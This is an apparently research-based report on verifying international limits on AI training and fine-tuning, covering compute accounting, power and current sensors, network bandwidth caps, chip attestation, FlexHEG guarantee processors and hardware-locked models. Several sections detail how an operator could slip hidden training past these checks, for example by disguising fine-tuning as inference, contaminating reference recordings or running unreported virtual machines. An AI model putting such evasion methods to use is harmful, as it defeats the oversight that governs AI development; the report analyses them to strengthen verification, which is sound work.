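Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme would not work against a company determined to cheat. They worry most about work done on outside compute and capabilities research labeled as something else, both of which can happen without deliberate deception. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat, though nobody has built the system. In the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they are not very confident in any given detail.

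### The hours left over

Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4e14 useful FLOP per second, the total is about 1e25 FLOP, ten times the large case. The table shows how much training would fit into the hours that no verified entry accounts for, treating the 6% error as a share of total compute.

| Unaccounted share | Chip-hours | FLOP | Small fine-tunes that would fit | Share of the large case |
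|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,200 | 1.0e22 | 250 | 1% |
| 1% | 72,000 | 1.0e23 | 2,500 | 10% |
| 6% | 432,000 | 6.2e23 | 14,800 | 62% |

If the auditor can explain all but 1% of the hours in a month, the large case could not have happened in that month. It also could not have happened with 6% unexplained, but the margin is thin, and a violator could continue the run into the next month. Six percent of these chips would complete the run in 48 days, and 1% would complete it in 289. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained hours over the whole life of the agreement. To rule out a run of 1e24 FLOP over a full year, it would have to account for all but 0.8% of the hours.

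The calculation also depends on how fast the hidden work could run. A rate of 4e14 is realistic for ordinary training, but a cautious verifier would assume the chip's theoretical peak, which is about 2.5 times as high with 16-bit numbers and five times as high with 8-bit ones. At the 8-bit peak, half the work in the large case could be done in 1% of a month's hours. Reinforcement learning, however, usually runs well below 4e14. The 1% result therefore looks fairly safe for one month, but the 6% result does not.

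Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run at least 100 times slower. If 1% of computing capacity is unaccounted for, a run using only that share would be 100 times slower than one openly using all the chips. If 6% is unaccounted for, the run would be only about 17 times slower.

Auditors also need to check idle time. Dean and Larsen's example company reports 7% of its compute as idle, which covers spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in service. On 10,000 chips, this is 504,000 chip-hours a month, or 73% of the large case. An auditor who accepted the idle figure without evidence such as power readings would leave a larger gap than the 6% error.

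The precision required for the small case is out of reach. The verifier would have to account for all but four millionths of the month's chip-hours, and ordinary breakdowns cause larger gaps. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would have about 144 failures in 30 days. If each one stopped an eight-chip server for an hour, these genuine outages would add up to enough chip-hours for about 40 small fine-tunes.

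An error of 6% is more tolerable for Dean and Larsen's purpose, which is to limit the overall share of compute spent on capabilities research. In the blog version, they suggest capping that share at 15%, down from 66% in the example. If the true figure were 21%, the company would still have cut it by more than two-thirds. The same error would be too large for enforcing a ban on individual runs, unless the runs were very large or the company was small.

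### Clusters too small to register

Any register needs a threshold below which owners don't have to declare their chips. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets it at the computing power of 16 H100s, which on their own would be far too slow for the large case. But many small clusters can work together on one training run over the internet.

The treaty already forbids this, since it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the ban would be hard to enforce, because the owner of a single small cluster could deny that it belongs to a larger one. MIRI now proposes that a cluster also count as large if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed,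 and the original rule let an owner gather many of them in one place without registering.

MIRI says the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and would require five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, estimates a cost increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 1e25 FLOP. Both figures come from a simulator that extrapolates well beyond published experiments. The change doesn't affect the small case, which 16 H100s can already handle.

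Rahman expects the most from measures that don't depend on detecting the computation itself. Based on judgment rather than tests, Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programs rate high against private groups but low against states, because a government can keep its own staff out of reach of a foreign program. Short-notice inspections rate medium against both. Monitoring internet traffic rates very low against both, because dispersed training needs no more bandwidth than an ordinary household connection provides and nearly all traffic is encrypted.

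The case for relying on whistleblowers depends on the size of the secret network. MIRI argues that such a network would have tens of thousands of sites, all needing technicians, and that at least one technician would talk. That may be true of training a frontier model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one takes less compute, and Rahman notes that it is also easier to spread across sites. Ten clusters just under the threshold could supply the compute for the large case in about six months, ignoring losses from slow connections. A few people could maintain ten sites, so the verifier would depend much more on an accurate chip count. Location checks would help with new chips, but Rahman warns that many older chips cannot be upgraded to support these checks and will remain usable for years.

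## Telling fine-tuning from ordinary use by current, power and network traffic

A register of workloads is only useful if the verifier can check its entries. If an operator reports that a chip spent the night answering customers' questions, an inspector could check that report against measurements taken from outside the chip. A sensor that the verifier owns doesn't read the model, data or code, and the operator's software can't change its readings. Baker and colleagues include such sensors among six possible layers of verification, but warn that they still pose unsolved technical problems.

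### Why training leaves a different trace

A chip that serves a model runs only forward passes, in two phases. It first processes all the tokens of the prompt together (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode, so the chip draws current differently in each phase.

Training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same tokens because it adds a backward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The optimizer then updates the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this step distinguishes training most clearly, because it causes a brief, deep dip in power. The dip is shorter for an adapter because it has far fewer weights to update.

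When many chips train one model together, they must also synchronize. Each chip computes gradients, the numbers that determine how far to shift each weight, from its own share of the data. Then all the chips pause to combine their results. An H100's power falls by about 80% during the pause, according to *EasyRider* (2026), and the power draw of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The chips exchange gradients over the network after each round of forward and backward passes, as *HyGra* (2026) describes, so network traffic follows the same cycle. Serving customers usually produces no such regular cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

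### Classifiers that have seen training before

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that adds up gradients over several batches before each update. A classifier trained on labeled recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data.

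Rahman and Tajdari sampled chips' built-in readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once per second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. The data included 42 LoRA runs and 152 runs that split models of 7 to 70 billion parameters across several chips. This method needs no extra sensor, but an operator who controls the software could forge the readings. It therefore depends on tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist in the form required.

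Both teams also tried to disguise training. Their classifiers did worst on adapter training mixed with inference when trained without examples of that disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized as little as 43% of it. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught 48–88%, and at least 98% after the team added a rule that detects the optimizer's dip.

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. That is a serious slowdown for a run on thousands of chips, but not for a small run. With speed cut by 69%, a 29-hour run on one chip would take about four days.

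### Kimpson's test of a signature for permitted work

A classifier that learns from examples of forbidden training may miss training that looks different. Scher and Thiergart proposed recording permitted work instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm what the chips were running, and record the resulting signals as a signature. They could then check later activity against the signature without continuous access to the code. They might need to review the code again if the activity didn't match, and would need access to record a signature for each new type of workload.

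*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on one H200. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs, using the same small language model (168 million parameters) for every AI workload. The permitted work was prefill, decode and idling. The forbidden work included full fine-tuning and LoRA, both openly and under five kinds of disguise, such as running training alongside inference. Kimpson did not test reinforcement learning or the diluted adapter training that had been hardest for the earlier classifiers.

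The detector divides the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, mostly describing how quickly the current fluctuates. An algorithm called an isolation forest, trained only on windows of permitted work, gives a high score to any window that random splits of the data can easily separate from the others. The alarm threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a second set of permitted recordings exceed. To avoid reacting to single odd windows, the detector raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

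This detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, although it was built without any examples of training. Kimpson also ran it continuously over one day's recordings, which contained 188 usable episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, hidden between stretches of permitted inference. The detector caught all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

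That false-alarm figure is weak evidence of how the monitor performs on a busy chip, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was generating text, but with so little data the true rate during generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The day's recordings included no prefill. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large site, since 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour.

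An alarm also doesn't show that anyone trained a model. The detector's alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and the detector also flagged a training run that discarded every update. It detects departures from the declaration, so an agreement would have to require operators to declare everything they run. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

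The result is still promising for small runs. Compute accounting cannot find 29 missing chip-hours at a large data center, but a sensor on the right chip might detect the run within seconds. Even the two-minute fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model is within the range of episode lengths Kimpson tested. Applying the result to these models is an inference, because both are far larger than Kimpson's and the 70-billion-parameter model's 16-bit weights don't fit in one H100's memory. The verifier would also need sensors on nearly every chip, because Kimpson did not test one sensor on several chips at once.

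### When the reference recording is wrong

The reference recordings of permitted work have to come from the operator's own chips, so the operator could corrupt them. Some errors would be obvious to any inspector. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time.

Other mistakes give no warning. If some training slips into the recordings used to set the threshold, its high scores raise the threshold. When the threshold is set at the top 5% of scores, training that makes up about 5% of the recordings is enough to raise the threshold into the range of training scores. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, and detection of the hardest disguise fell from 100% to zero. The monitor still appeared to work well because permitted work was even less likely to cause an alarm.

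The recordings that the detector learns from as examples of normal use can also include training. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of these recordings, the detector flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged every window of LoRA.

An honest mistake can do the same damage. In one test, the detector was trained only on decode, but the recordings used to set its threshold also included idling. The detector scored the idle windows as unusual, which pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, again without raising an alarm on permitted work.

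Inspectors can check a monitor by running some training themselves. This would have exposed the mistake with idling, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. It would not have exposed the 18 contaminated windows, because the monitor they affected still caught more than 99% of ordinary training and failed only on disguised training. The inspectors' test therefore has to resemble what an operator might hide. Kimpson also recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In an exploratory check, a monitor using a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

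### One meter for a whole building

A single meter on a data center's power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of sensors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their detector looks for the cycle of computing and communicating, which repeats about once a second. The timing of a real run drifts, so they used an algorithm from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can follow a slowly changing frequency.

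When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. The most effective disguise escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day. In a separate experiment on a 30-million-parameter model, that disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to a model the size of the one in the large case, that case would take nearly twice as long.

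All the detection rates come from simulated power traces and are for a main run that takes 90% of the site's peak AI power. Four smaller fine-tuning runs shared another 5%, but the simulation treated them as background, present whether or not the operator was breaking the rules. A fine-tune on one eight-chip server at a site with 10,000 chips would use less than 0.1% of the power, so this meter would be very unlikely to detect it. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that if an agreement permits some training, the meter will detect that too, without showing which run caused the signal or how large it was.

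Some operators may smooth their power use for ordinary engineering reasons. *EasyRider* describes a power supply for server racks that protects the grid by using batteries and other components to spread sudden swings over 30 seconds or more. The one-second cycle would largely disappear in measurements taken from outside. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the energy storage and the chips, which works only if the verifier can install one there.

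The total energy used might seem to offer another check, since every operation costs some. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham write a chip's power as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The meter measures only P. The operator influences r through the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. If the declared work uses less energy per operation than the verifier has to allow for, the difference can power hidden work.

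Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a format that the chip processes faster. It fell to 5.9% under the most favorable assumptions, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work. If 5.9% also applied to 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, the hidden work could still reach about 1.5e24 operations, more than the large case. Power readings can therefore only supplement compute accounting.

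### Slow links between groups of chips

Network traffic can also reveal training. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes software that identifies training jobs among tens of thousands of chips from records of data flows between machines. The software was designed to diagnose faults for a cooperative operator, so it provides little evidence that the method would work against an operator who is trying to hide training. Capturing and storing the contents of the traffic would give a verifier much stronger evidence.

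A verifier could make the network too slow for training instead of looking for signs of training in the traffic. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a similar arrangement and a looser alternative that caps the total number of connected chips or the bandwidth between them.

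The method works because inference needs to move much less data than training. Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each pod would send and receive about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second in each direction. A pod running inference needs at most about 85 KB per second for tokens, about 1.5 million times less.

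Newer techniques for training over slow connections narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB per second. To make such training about 100 times slower, they suggest a limit of one megabit per second, or 125 KB per second. They estimate that splitting the model's layers across pods would process at most 1,250 tokens per second under this limit, even with generous compression. Llama's actual training processed about 2,000 times as many.

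The table shows how long one exchange would take for a 70-billion-parameter model, at the suggested limit and at a looser limit of 1 MB per second. The adapter has 200 million weights, and each number takes two bytes before compression.

| Data sent between pods | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 125 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 140 GB | 39 hours | 13 days |
| Full gradients, compressed 100-fold | 1.4 GB | 23 minutes | 3.1 hours |
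| Adapter update | 0.4 GB | 6.7 minutes | 53 minutes |

A training run may need thousands of exchanges, so either limit would stop ordinary full fine-tuning across pods. The limits would also affect permitted work. Loading the Llama model into a pod at 125 KB per second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to make sure that no gradients were sent during those periods or over a concealed radio link. Models that generate images or video might not work under the limit at all.

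Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in less than two years. They calculated their bandwidth figures from published data about Llama and distributed training, and they call the proposed limit illustrative. They have not tested it in a working data center.

### Small runs, adapters and reinforcement learning

Bandwidth limits would not slow the small case, because it can run within a single pod. A pod of 128 H100s, each running at 4e14 FLOP per second, would finish it in about 14 minutes. The large case would take the same pod 226 days, compared with 2.9 days on 10,000 chips with fast connections, so the limits could delay it considerably.

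Adapters weaken that protection. The reinforcement-learning paper *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate one round of attempts. At 1 MB per second, exchanging the adapter would add less than seven minutes to each round. At 125 KB per second, it would make each round about four times as long, still far short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. This calculation assumes that an adapter can absorb the results of such a large run, which none of these studies tested.

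A stricter limit might help. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token but expect that compression could reduce this to less than one bit. The limit could then fall to about 5 KB per second without slowing inference, and at that rate the adapter exchange would take 22 hours. But a violator could try to compress the adapter update too.

Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference. In one set of measurements in *RollPacker* (2025), generating attempts took 71% of the time, grading them with another model 7%, and training 22%. *SRT* (2026) reports that generation took an average of 65% of the time across four algorithms, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Generation's share of the time is much larger than its one-quarter share of the FLOP in the large case, because it uses the chips less efficiently.

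If the same chips do all three jobs, a sensor should detect a training signal only during the updates. By RollPacker's figures, a brief recording at a random moment would have roughly a one-in-five chance of catching an update, while a continuous monitor should eventually catch one. If the operator uses separate chips for generation, those chips never run a backward pass. They run the same inference software as a customer-facing service, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), although the pattern of requests differs from that of ordinary serving. A verifier who counted only the chip-hours that looked like training could therefore miss more than three-quarters of the run.

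None of this has direct experimental support yet. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test reinforcement learning either, and it is not among the categories of training that Rahman and Tajdari list. Their measurements show that sensors can identify supervised fine-tuning, including LoRA, on the chips they tested. It is reasonable to infer that the same sensors would identify the update stage of reinforcement learning, since it uses the same backward passes and optimizer steps.

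Bandwidth limits have a similar weakness. The limit allows pods that only generate attempts to send out their tokens, but these pods also need to receive the updated weights. At 1 MB per second, each transfer would take 39 hours for a full 70-billion-parameter model, so the pods would be working with badly outdated weights. An adapter would take only seven minutes. Scher and Thiergart warn that interconnect limits may lose their effect if inference comes to account for most training compute, and reinforcement learning has already moved a long way in that direction.

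## Chips that report or limit what they run

A chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning runs the same software as one that serves customers, so the two are hard to tell apart with outside sensors. After the first training update, however, the reinforcement learning chip runs different weights. If it could reliably report which weights and code it had loaded, the verifier would see the change. Commercial products already offer such reports, and cloud customers use them to check that nobody has altered their software. More ambitious designs would add a second processor that can also block forbidden work.

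### Attestation step by step

An attestation is a statement, signed with a chip's own secret key, about what the chip has loaded. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the usual process. During manufacture, the vendor fuses a unique secret key into the chip and issues certificates that link the chip's signatures to the vendor. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the permanent start-up code through the firmware and operating system to the application. A protected register combines the hashes, usually by the rule

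m_new = H(m_old ‖ h)

where h is the hash of the next component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. The final number, called the measurement, therefore depends on every component and on their order. Once a trusted program is running, it can hash the model weights and settings and add those too.

The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report with the measurement, the firmware version and the same random number, which proves that the report was made after the request. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the vendor, and rejects firmware with known flaws. It then compares the measurement with the one it expected. The measurement is a hash, which doesn't show what a program does, so the verifier must first inspect the program's source code and confirm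 that this code produces the measured file.

Attestation is easy to confuse with secure boot, in which a chip refuses to load firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot needs only a public key on the chip, which the owner may read but must not be able to replace. Attestation needs a private key to sign its reports, and anyone who extracts that key can forge them.

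The prover usually owns the machine, so the software also needs protection from the prover. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides this by isolating a program and encrypting its memory. Early versions covered small programs on ordinary processors. Nvidia's H100 has its own key and report, and can encrypt its link to the main processor. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation as a feature of its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips and the connections between them, which VentureBeat calls a first. The rack has since gone into production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. It has far more computing power than the small case needs.

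### Certifying inference or a declared fine-tune

To certify that a machine only ran inference, the verifier would approve a software package with an inference program and no training code. The program would load only weights whose hash matched the registered one. This would also rule out most reinforcement learning on that machine, because the updated weights would not load. The operator could still use the unchanged model's answers as training data elsewhere.

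The measurement must cover everything that affects the model's behavior. Gloria Z cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the firm Trail of Bits emphasized gaps in what is measured. Settings and launch options can change what a program does without changing its hash. A launch option can also load an adapter from an extra file, which a report covering only the program and the original weights would miss. Someone who takes control of the operating system can also change the contents of memory after the measurement.

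To certify a declared fine-tuning run, the approved package would contain a training program that records the hashes of the starting weights, data, settings and finished weights. The chip would sign this record. A verifier could then confirm that these inputs produced this model and calculate the run's compute from the number of tokens.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, and the startup Mithril Security built a proof of concept called AICert. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found on most server motherboards. The module measures the machine's firmware and system files, then ties the training configuration and data to the resulting weights in a certificate. Anyone who has the data can check that its hash matches the certificate.

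AICert works only for fine-tuning with public data on chips rented in Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested how well it resists attack. Protected AI chips were planned as a later addition. Aguirre and Millet also write that a verifier could confirm that a run introduced no backdoors, but they list detecting poisoned data and models as an unsolved problem. The certificate shows which data went into the run, but someone still has to judge whether that data was harmless.

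The larger limitation is that a certificate for one run gives no information about other runs. Gloria Z notes that an operator could start a second virtual machine, running different software, beside the one that reports to the verifier. The reports might seem to account for every chip while 1% of the computing power went elsewhere. At a site with 10,000 chips, that 1% could complete the large case within a year and the small case in 17 minutes.

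Requiring every chip to report would narrow the gap. The verifier could also request, at random moments, a quick calculation that uses the declared weights. If the chip had replaced those weights, the result would arrive too late. Gloria Z still lists a tight limit on unreported computing among the problems with no settled design.

### A second processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal to put a checking device next to each AI chip. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency originated the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. The processor could sign claims such as "this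 model took less than X FLOP to train" without revealing anything else. It could also enforce rules by stopping a computation that would break them.

If a chip only reports what it runs, inspectors just need to be able to tell afterwards that someone opened its enclosure, so seals and cameras may be enough. If the chip enforces limits, the enclosure must disable it before an intruder can remove the controls. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest surrounding the chip with a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when something pierces it. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone cut the power. If the sensors detected a breach, the device could erase its keys and destroy the chip with a voltage surge.

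Designers also have to choose where to put the guarantee processor. A processor on the AI chip itself could best monitor what the chip does and would be hardest to remove, but only the chip's manufacturer could put it there. Petrie and Aarne favor the network card, which carries traffic between servers and which other companies can make. They estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, compared with 3% for the faster links between neighboring chips.

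The network card is a weaker place to check small runs, because they fit in a single server and their gradients never need to cross the network. The card would have to read the AI chip's memory instead. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings, and that Nvidia's confidential computing, as of April 2025, blocked outside devices from taking them.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

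Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is a FLOP counter for a run on many chips. Each guarantee processor keeps a table listing every chip that contributed to its data and how many operations each had done. Whenever it sends data, it attaches the table. The receiver adds any new chips to its own table and, for those already listed, keeps the higher number.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With the table, which lists each chip's operations separately, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A table with a million entries would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

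Data from outside the system could conceal earlier training, so Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for it or proof that it had existed for some time, perhaps three months. A fine-tune always starts with such data, namely the existing weights. For a cap on fine-tuning, the auditor could certify the registered weights and start the count at zero. The count would then accumulate over later rounds of training. Two separate fine-tunes of the same original would have separate counts, because neither contributes to the other, so the verifier would have to add them together.

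The waiting period alone is a weak safeguard. In Petrie and Aarne's example, an operator limited to 1e26 FLOP per run could reach 1e27 by restarting ten times, which would take at least 30 months. Under the draft treaty's post-training limit of 1e23 FLOP, ten restarts would likewise add up to 1e24 FLOP, the large case.

The guarantee processor must also determine what the AI chip is calculating. A single chip in a large job may appear to do only ordinary matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne propose that the operator declare each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processor repeats a random portion to check the result. Software could then analyze the verified record for signs of training. They list detecting gradient descent and reinforcement learning as goals for later development, so an automatic ban on fine-tuning would depend on software that does not yet exist.

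### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne think a version added to existing servers could be in use within two to four years if integration is straightforward. Scher and Thiergart think one such version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. Building the processor into new AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts.

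They estimate that a serious outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results into a working system.

An early FlexHEG prototype was meant to show the idea with off-the-shelf parts, without meeting the full security requirements. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expected it to cost less than $5,000 a unit (*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2024). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes FlexHEG as conceptual and recommends pursuing two simpler mechanisms in parallel. One makes chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new license. The other restricts which chips can work together and, like the bandwidth limits, would not stop a small run.

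In June 2026, Gloria Z judged protected virtual machines to be closer to practical use than approaches that need new chips. Petrie and Aarne had wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that it could be installed in the big data centers planned for the rest of the decade. Chips installed without it may stay in service for years.

### Chips and models with fewer uses

A chip that could run a model but not train one would make much of this checking unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies whose development has to start early. Such chips are hard to design because training uses the same basic arithmetic as inference. A chip flexible enough to run many different models could probably also compute gradients, though perhaps slowly. Designers would have to remove something that only training needs, such as fast connections for exchanging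 gradients, but small training runs on a single chip need few of those connections.

At the extreme, a manufacturer could build one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits, so that nobody could retrain them on that chip. Gloria Z objects that such chips require a special manufacturing process and would suit the industry poorly, since companies release new models often and need to shift computing power between them. Fixed weights also don't rule out fine-tuning. If the chip has writable memory for an adapter and circuits that apply it, the owner can train the adapter on another machine and load it. A verifier would need to check whether the chip accepts adapters and, if it does, which one is loaded.

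A model can also be tied to approved hardware. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tested two ways to do this, assuming an attacker who has the model's weights but no approved chip.

"Hard locking" scrambles the weights with a key derived from physical properties of the approved chip. Its strength depends on how unpredictable those properties are. A key based on the chip's timing has fewer than 20 bits of randomness, so there are at most about a million possible keys. Clifford and colleagues estimate that testing each key takes 1.3 seconds for a small image model, so trying them all would take at most 16 days. A key based on the start-up state of the chip's memory has more than 256 bits, far too many to try, but needs firmware support that current chips lack.

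"Soft locking" trains the model to work well in the approved chip's number format or pattern of omitted weights, and badly in others. The training minimizes

L_lock = L_a + λ(ε − L_u)²

where L_a is the model's error on approved hardware, L_u is its error elsewhere, ε is the high error the developer wants there, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. In one test, an image classifier was right 94% of the time in the approved configuration and 10% of the time in another. With ten categories to choose from, 10% is what guessing would achieve.

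Clifford and colleagues then tried to undo the lock by retraining. This took about as much compute as the original training and did not always restore the model's performance. If the result held for a 70-billion-parameter model, unlocking it would take about 6e24 FLOP, and a 4.2e19 FLOP fine-tune would be useless without an approved chip. This is a long extrapolation, because the retraining tests used BERT (an early language model) and an image classifier, both far smaller.

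An attacker may not need to retrain the model to get around the lock. Imitating the approved configuration in software roughly halved a language model's speed, which would be a minor inconvenience for someone running a small fine-tune. Adding noise to the weights sometimes weakened the lock. Locking is aimed at people without approved hardware, and does not by itself stop the owner of an approved chip from training the model further.

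### Keys, factories and states

All of these schemes depend on keys staying secret, and attestation also depends on the vendor. Anyone who controls the vendor's certifying key could produce valid reports for software that never ran, even without a chip. Gloria Z considers this the biggest open question, since a government might pressure a vendor in its own country. Possible remedies include requiring signatures from several parties, or generating each chip's key from tiny random variations in its silicon so the vendor never has to create one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest pairing two guarantee processors, one made by each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree.

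The factories need watching as well. Aarne and Petrie propose on-site observers, cameras, sealed shipping and the close examination of about one finished device in 1,000. If p is the share examined and n the number of compromised devices, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices, but 0.8% for the eight in a single server, which are enough for the small case. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even a few compromised chips would allow violations of rules on fine-tuning.

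Physical protection against a government is the weakest part. In April 2025, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. They protect small security processors, whereas an AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat that has to pass through or around the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a state could probably break into the best enclosures available, at an unknown cost per device. An expensive attack might be impractical on the thousands of chips in the large case but still worthwhile for a single server.

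Proponents reply that perfect security is unnecessary because inspections, cameras and intelligence agencies could also catch a cheater. They also expect commercial demand to pay for much of the security work. AI companies already use protected hardware to reassure customers about privacy, and Gloria Z argues that most of the known flaws are fixable. But she also concedes that a company selling privacy gains little from making its product resist a foreign government. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the dependence on hardware, but the think tank IFP calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

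Governments could also misuse chips that follow rules set remotely. Petrie and colleagues would require several states to sign each rule change, or leave out enforcement. Dalrymple originally envisioned going further, with devices that would apply agreed rules by themselves, without any authority knowing where they were. Petrie and colleagues came to doubt that this was feasible, partly because a chip can't observe its owner's intentions and partly because early devices would need physical inspections.

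Even a device that works perfectly controls only the chips that carry it. Petrie and colleagues accept that some computing power will always remain outside the system, and expect FlexHEG to govern only the most compute-intensive AI development. Encrypting a model so that only approved devices can decrypt it could extend FlexHEG's reach to small fine-tunes, because nobody could retrain the model on an ordinary chip. The developer has to encrypt the model before releasing its weights, and a single compromised device could be enough to leak them.

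## Recording a data center's traffic and re-running samples of it

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's maker can't rely on the chip's own reports, but could record what enters and leaves groups of chips, then recompute a sample to check whether the registered weights produce the recorded outputs. This combines hardware-based and model-based verification, since the records come from measurements on the hardware and the test uses the model's weights. It could support the claim that a site's chips only run inference, which is the first example listed in *AI Verification is needed* by Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds verification prototypes.

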